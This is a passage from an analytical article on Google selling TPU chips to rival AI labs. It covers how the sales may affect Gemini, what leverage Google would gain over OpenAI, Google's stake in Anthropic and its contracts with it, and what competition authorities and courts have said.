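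The models that Google trains in 2027 will be a better test of whether direct sales hold Gemini back, but too many other things will affect Gemini's ranking to isolate the effect of those sales. Google replaced the head of its AI lab in August, lost several leading researchers, and was increasingly using AI to help build its next models. Any of these changes could move Gemini by a place or two, and so could release dates, since each lab tends to rank higher just after releasing a model.

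Rankings also compare Gemini with competitors that Google supplies with chips. If Anthropic uses TPUs to improve Claude, Gemini can fall in the rankings because of Google's chip sales, even if those sales didn't leave DeepMind short of chips or make Gemini any worse.

The most direct evidence would be a list of the training runs and experiments that Google cancelled, shrank or postponed because it had promised the compute to customers. Bloomberg's article comes closest to providing one, but its most specific examples involve projects outside Gemini or date from before the largest sales. Without such a list, the evidence best supports the conclusion that serving outside customers has displaced some of Google's research and somewhat reduced its capacity to serve Gemini's users, but how much it has hurt Gemini's quality is unknown.

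### What an order from OpenAI would change

The planned sale could hurt Gemini by leaving it with fewer chips or by making OpenAI's models better. Either can happen without the other, and both count in the inequality for deciding whether Google should sell.

| | OpenAI would otherwise use other chips | OpenAI would otherwise go without |
|---|---|---|
| Google's suppliers make extra TPUs for the order | Little effect on Gemini | Gemini keeps its compute, but OpenAI gets stronger |
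| The TPUs come from Google's existing supply | Gemini may lose compute, but OpenAI is no stronger | Gemini may lose compute, and OpenAI gets stronger |

How many of the chips are extra depends largely on when OpenAI wants them. According to 龙, Pichai said in October that a customer would now find it extremely hard to secure compute for 2027. If OpenAI gets many TPUs early that year, someone else will probably have to wait, though not necessarily DeepMind. Google could delay a cloud customer it has not yet promised a date, and Pichai's rule suggests it would try this first.

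The size of the order matters as much as its date. The estimate for Anthropic implies that suppliers will ship less than 17.5 GW of TPUs between July 2026 and December 2027. An order of one gigawatt from OpenAI would take at least 6% of that. An order of three would take at least 17%, and more than a third of all TPUs would then go directly to the two companies whose models ranked above Gemini in November. Pichai would find it much harder to argue that Google was selling only chips not needed for Gemini.

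OpenAI could probably do much of the same work on other chips, since it has arranged many gigawatts of computing capacity from Nvidia, AMD and others. But several of those projects are late, so TPUs that arrived in 2027 could add to its compute that year, even if in later years they only replaced Nvidia systems. It would not matter much whether OpenAI bought the TPUs for training or for inference, because moving inference to TPUs would free GPUs that it could use to train its next model.

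A year's delay could hurt Gemini more than usual in 2027. Pichai told investors in October that AI was already helping Google train and release models faster, and that he expected this to accelerate over the next 12 months, NetEase reports. If he is right, a lab with a better model in early 2027 can use it to build the next one sooner, and its lead may grow. Chips delivered to OpenAI that year would then help OpenAI more, and hurt Gemini more, than the same number delivered in 2028.

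## Would supplying OpenAI give Google power over it?

Google would gain some power over OpenAI, mostly over when OpenAI gets new chips and what it pays for them. Google could not easily stop OpenAI from operating, because TPUs would be only part of OpenAI's computing capacity. One gigawatt of TPUs would be about 8% of the roughly 12 GW that OpenAI may want by the end of 2027. OpenAI would be more exposed if it rented the chips from Google than if it owned them.

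| What Google might do | If OpenAI rents from Google | If OpenAI owns the systems |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off supply | Stop the service, or decline to renew the contract | Refuse to sell more chips |
| Put Gemini first | Delay access to new generations | Delay deliveries of new generations |
| Raise prices | On all the TPUs OpenAI uses, at renewal | Only on new systems, parts and support |
| Withhold updates and repairs | Let the service get worse | Leave OpenAI to maintain the systems alone |
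| Learn about OpenAI's plans | From orders, support requests and patterns of use | From orders and support requests |

If OpenAI leased TPUs from Oracle, Oracle would control the machines. Google could then put pressure on OpenAI only through Oracle, which would want to keep a large customer.

### Cutting off a renter or an owner

Google runs the machines it rents out, so it could suspend a customer's access within minutes, though doing so without cause would normally breach the contract. The more realistic danger is that Google will want the chips for Gemini when the contract ends. OpenAI would then have to find other chips and a building with power, which can take more than a year.

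A company that owns its chips and building can keep using them whatever Google decides, as long as the software runs without a live connection to Google, but it still depends on Google's compiler. Google couldn't disable a finished model by withholding updates, because a copy of the compiler that works today will keep working. But a new model may use operations that an old compiler handles badly, and an unpatched security flaw could force OpenAI to take machines offline. OpenAI could do more of this work itself if Google published the source code of its TPU-specific compiler, as Patel and colleagues urged in 2025.

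If Google withheld repairs, that would also harm OpenAI only slowly. If 3% of the chips failed each year and Google sent no replacements, about 89% would still work after four years. A broken optical switch could do more damage, because each switch connects many chips and few other companies could supply a compatible one.

A company that owns its TPUs is most vulnerable when it needs the next generation. If the next generation cut the cost of training as much as Google says TPU 8t does, and Google kept it for Gemini, OpenAI's older TPUs would soon look expensive to run and expand. But OpenAI could buy Nvidia's newest chips instead. If those cost 20% more than the new TPUs for the same work, Google's refusal would cost OpenAI that extra 20%, plus the expense of moving its software.

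### New generations and renewal prices

Google gives its own frontier models priority, so Gemini would probably get new TPUs before OpenAI did, even if OpenAI owned its existing systems. OpenAI could ask for fixed delivery dates, with payments if Google missed them, but Google would be unlikely to promise a competitor the same treatment as Gemini.

Google also designs each generation of TPUs largely around its own models, so a chip that suits Gemini may suit OpenAI's models less well. A very large customer might gain some influence over the design, but only by telling Google what its future models will need.

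Google's power over prices depends on how much it would cost OpenAI to leave. Suppose OpenAI rents TPUs for $100 million a year, equivalent Nvidia systems would cost $120 million a year, and moving the software would cost $50 million. Over a new five-year contract, the move would add $10 million a year to the cost of using Nvidia. Google could therefore charge almost $130 million a year without making it cheaper for OpenAI to leave. If OpenAI kept its models running on both kinds of chip, moving would cost almost nothing, and Google could charge only about $120 million a year.

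In a shortage, Google could charge OpenAI more, because OpenAI might not find equivalent systems elsewhere at a reasonable price. A company that owned its TPUs could wait for prices to fall before replacing them, but one that rented them would have to pay the higher price or lose the capacity.

### What Google could learn

Google would learn from an order how much compute OpenAI expects to have and when, perhaps more than a year in advance. The mix of TPU 8t and TPU 8i chips would give Google some idea of how much of that compute was for training.

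Support requests could reveal more. If an OpenAI engineer complained that a certain pattern of messages between chips was slow, Google's engineers might work out that a new model was a mixture of experts, and roughly how many experts it had. If OpenAI rented the chips, Google could also watch power use and network traffic, which would show when a large training run began even if Google never looked at the data.

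Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US agency that enforces competition law, examined this problem in Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and in Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. Their report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), describes cloud companies getting information about their partners' finances, customers, development methods and confidential work on chip design. The staff thought cloud companies might be able to use this information to build competing products. They gave voice assistants as an example of products that might overlap, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*.

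OpenAI could limit what leaks to Google by doing most of its own debugging and by insisting that Google keep its support staff apart from the Gemini team. But it would struggle to detect a breach, because a Google researcher could use a hint about OpenAI's next model without leaving a trace. OpenAI already runs some of this risk, since it has been a Google Cloud customer since 2025.

### What would restrain Google

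OpenAI's best protection is its many other suppliers. It could turn to them if Google treated it badly, although the most advanced chips would still be scarce in 2027.

A contract could protect OpenAI from many of the remaining dangers. Besides delivery dates, OpenAI could negotiate several years of support, a stock of spare parts and an option to buy the next generation of chips at an agreed price. It could also ask Google to place the compiler's source code in escrow with an independent agent, who would release it if Google stopped supporting the chips.

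Cutting off OpenAI would also make Google's other TPU customers, including banks and AI labs, wonder whether they might be next. If customers withheld new business worth 5% of the $567.7 billion backlog that Rijo reports, Google would lose about $28 billion in revenue, almost as much as it would earn from selling a gigawatt of TPU systems.

Reputation is much weaker protection against delays. Customers would notice if Google shut down OpenAI's machines, but they couldn't easily tell whether a shipment was three months late because memory was scarce or because Google had used the chips for Gemini. OpenAI might not know either. Slow deliveries are therefore more likely than an outright refusal.

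A very large customer also has some power over its supplier, and OpenAI would have more of it as a renter than as a buyer. While OpenAI rents, it can threaten to leave at the end of the contract, which would cost Google years of income. Once OpenAI has paid for its own systems, Google has the money and OpenAI can only withhold future orders. Buying would leave Google with fewer ways to hurt OpenAI, but Google would also risk less by using them.

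OpenAI would have the most influence over Google shortly before delivery, when Google might have spent up to $24 billion on parts for a one-gigawatt order. Even then, Google could use the systems itself or sell them to someone else during a shortage. OpenAI could more credibly threaten to cancel when chips were plentiful.

### Anthropic's experience

Anthropic is already in the position OpenAI might enter, because its Claude models compete with Google's Gemini and run partly on Google's TPUs. Google is also one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

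Google holds 13.4% of Anthropic, or 1.77 billion shares, according to the final prospectus cited in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Those shares were worth about $147 billion at the offer price of $83. Google had invested about $23 billion before the stock-market listing and bought another $10 billion of shares in a private sale alongside it. The public offering and the private sale both closed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). The 13.4% does not count the extra shares that the underwriters bought, which reduce Google's stake by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points.

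The stake gives Google a share of Anthropic's value but almost no say in how the company is run. All of Google's shares are Class N, which generally carry no vote. They become voting shares if Google sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's November filing. The purchase agreement also capped Google's ownership. If the $10 billion purchase had taken Google over the cap, Google would have bought fewer shares and provided the rest of the money through a note, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) explains.

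Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share. A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors.

Google's contracts with Anthropic give it more influence over the company than its shares do. Anthropic must pay Google Cloud a large guaranteed minimum, and can draw the remaining $10 billion of Google's promised financing only under certain conditions. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) points out that suppliers also have rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent, but that these rights aren't evidence that any supplier has pressured it.

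Anthropic acknowledges the danger in its prospectus. It says that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts are hard to foresee or prevent. These companies might put their own computing needs, or those of other customers, "including competitors in which they have invested", ahead of Anthropic's. They might also use what they learn about Anthropic's business to compete with it. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are not evidence that Google has done any of this.

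The warning about favoured competitors applies even more clearly to OpenAI. If Google had too few TPUs for both labs, it would have a financial reason to supply Anthropic first. Google's stake in Anthropic would lose almost $15 billion on paper if Anthropic's value fell by 10%, and Google is not known to own any of OpenAI.

Cloud companies also have power over Anthropic because they sell its models. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where Amazon, Google and Microsoft bill the customers and keep a fee. Anthropic says this lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms on their platforms. OpenAI is about to sell its models through Google Cloud too, though it can reach customers directly through ChatGPT.

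To reduce its dependence, Anthropic spent years building software that assigns each job to the most suitable of its several types of chip. It is also leasing computing systems in data centres that partners run for it. Forlini reports that this programme, Anthropic Direct, will make up a growing share of its compute. But the leases Anthropic has signed through Broadcom are for TPU systems, so they let it avoid Google's cloud but not Google's chips.

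Google has also taken on risk to support these systems. According to Epoch AI, five companies have issued about $15.2 billion of loans to build 1.43 GW of data-centre capacity for Anthropic's expansion, and Google will provide conditional support if the tenant, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. If Google hurt Anthropic badly enough to leave those buildings empty, Google could end up paying for them.

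So far Google does not seem to have held Anthropic back much. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked above every Gemini model in late November, and Anthropic has kept ordering more TPUs. This is encouraging for OpenAI but far from conclusive, because Claude might have been even better if Anthropic's TPUs had arrived earlier.

### What competition authorities have said

The FTC staff report came out in January 2025, more than a year before Google announced direct TPU sales. It named three things to watch: access to computing and talent, the cost of switching suppliers, and the sensitive information that cloud companies receive. It did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, drew a stronger conclusion in the FTC's announcement, saying such partnerships "can create lock-in" and deprive start-ups of what they need.

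Two of the agency's commissioners, Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, dissented in part. Ferguson wrote, in a statement Holyoak joined, that AI could drive innovation and economic growth (Ferguson, 2025, *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*). He replaced Khan as chair later that month. In November 2026, Khan told Axios that the cloud companies' stakes in Anthropic create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, Lichtenberg reports.

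One of the staff's concerns was that a cloud company might limit the compute it offers to labs other than its partner. Google's partner is Anthropic, so a sale to OpenAI would instead provide compute to another lab. The concerns about switching costs and information would still apply. Google's stake in Anthropic has become much more important since the study, which put the investment at $2.55 billion.

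Britain's Competition and Markets Authority also examined that investment. In November 2024, before the TPU orders of 2025 and 2026, it decided that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic, so it did not open a full merger investigation.

A US court ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. The Justice Department at first proposed forcing Google to sell its stake in Anthropic, but dropped that demand in March 2025. In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors and banned exclusive contracts for distributing products including Search and the Gemini app. His order does not require Google to sell chips. Google appealed in January 2026.

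In the same case, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, testified in April 2025 that OpenAI had asked to use Google's search technology the previous summer and that Google had refused. Google had more to protect in search, its most valuable business, than it does in chips, but the refusal shows that it is sometimes willing to turn OpenAI down.

American competition law would give OpenAI limited help if Google refused to sell it TPUs. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004) that companies are generally free to choose their customers. But in *Aspen Skiing* (1985), it had upheld a ruling against a dominant ski company that stopped selling a profitable joint ticket with a smaller competitor. OpenAI might therefore have a better case if Google supplied it for years and then stopped than if Google never supplied it. OpenAI would also have to show that Google had monopoly power in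 a relevant market, which would be difficult in AI chips while Nvidia sells so many more.

In November 2025 the European Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, but not Google's, should face stricter competition rules. By early December 2026, no competition authority appeared to have commented on OpenAI's planned purchase. The companies would probably not need regulatory approval, because an ordinary purchase of equipment is not a merger.

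### Is Google a safer supplier than Nvidia?

The case for the sale is that it would weaken Nvidia's hold on the industry. 财联社 says relying too heavily on one supplier weakens OpenAI's bargaining position and puts its supply at risk. Nvidia also owns part of OpenAI and guarantees some of its future rent. If OpenAI had working software for TPUs, it could refuse a bad offer from Nvidia. Smaller companies might also benefit if Nvidia responded by lowering its prices.

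The argument against this is that Nvidia has less reason than Google to want OpenAI to fail. Nvidia earns most of its money from chips and sells more of them when OpenAI does well. As a supplier, Google also earns money when OpenAI succeeds, but it may lose much more if ChatGPT takes users from Search and Gemini. Google also learns about OpenAI and Anthropic, its strongest competitors, and owns a large part of Anthropic.

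Google's power over OpenAI would depend on how much compute it supplies. At 1 GW, OpenAI would probably gain more from having another supplier than it would lose by depending on a competitor. At 3 GW, TPUs could make up about a quarter of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2027. About a third of Anthropic's signed commitments already involve Google's chips or cloud. If Google then delayed a new generation of TPUs to help Gemini, it could slow down both labs, and they would have to compete with each other for whatever chips Nvidia had left.
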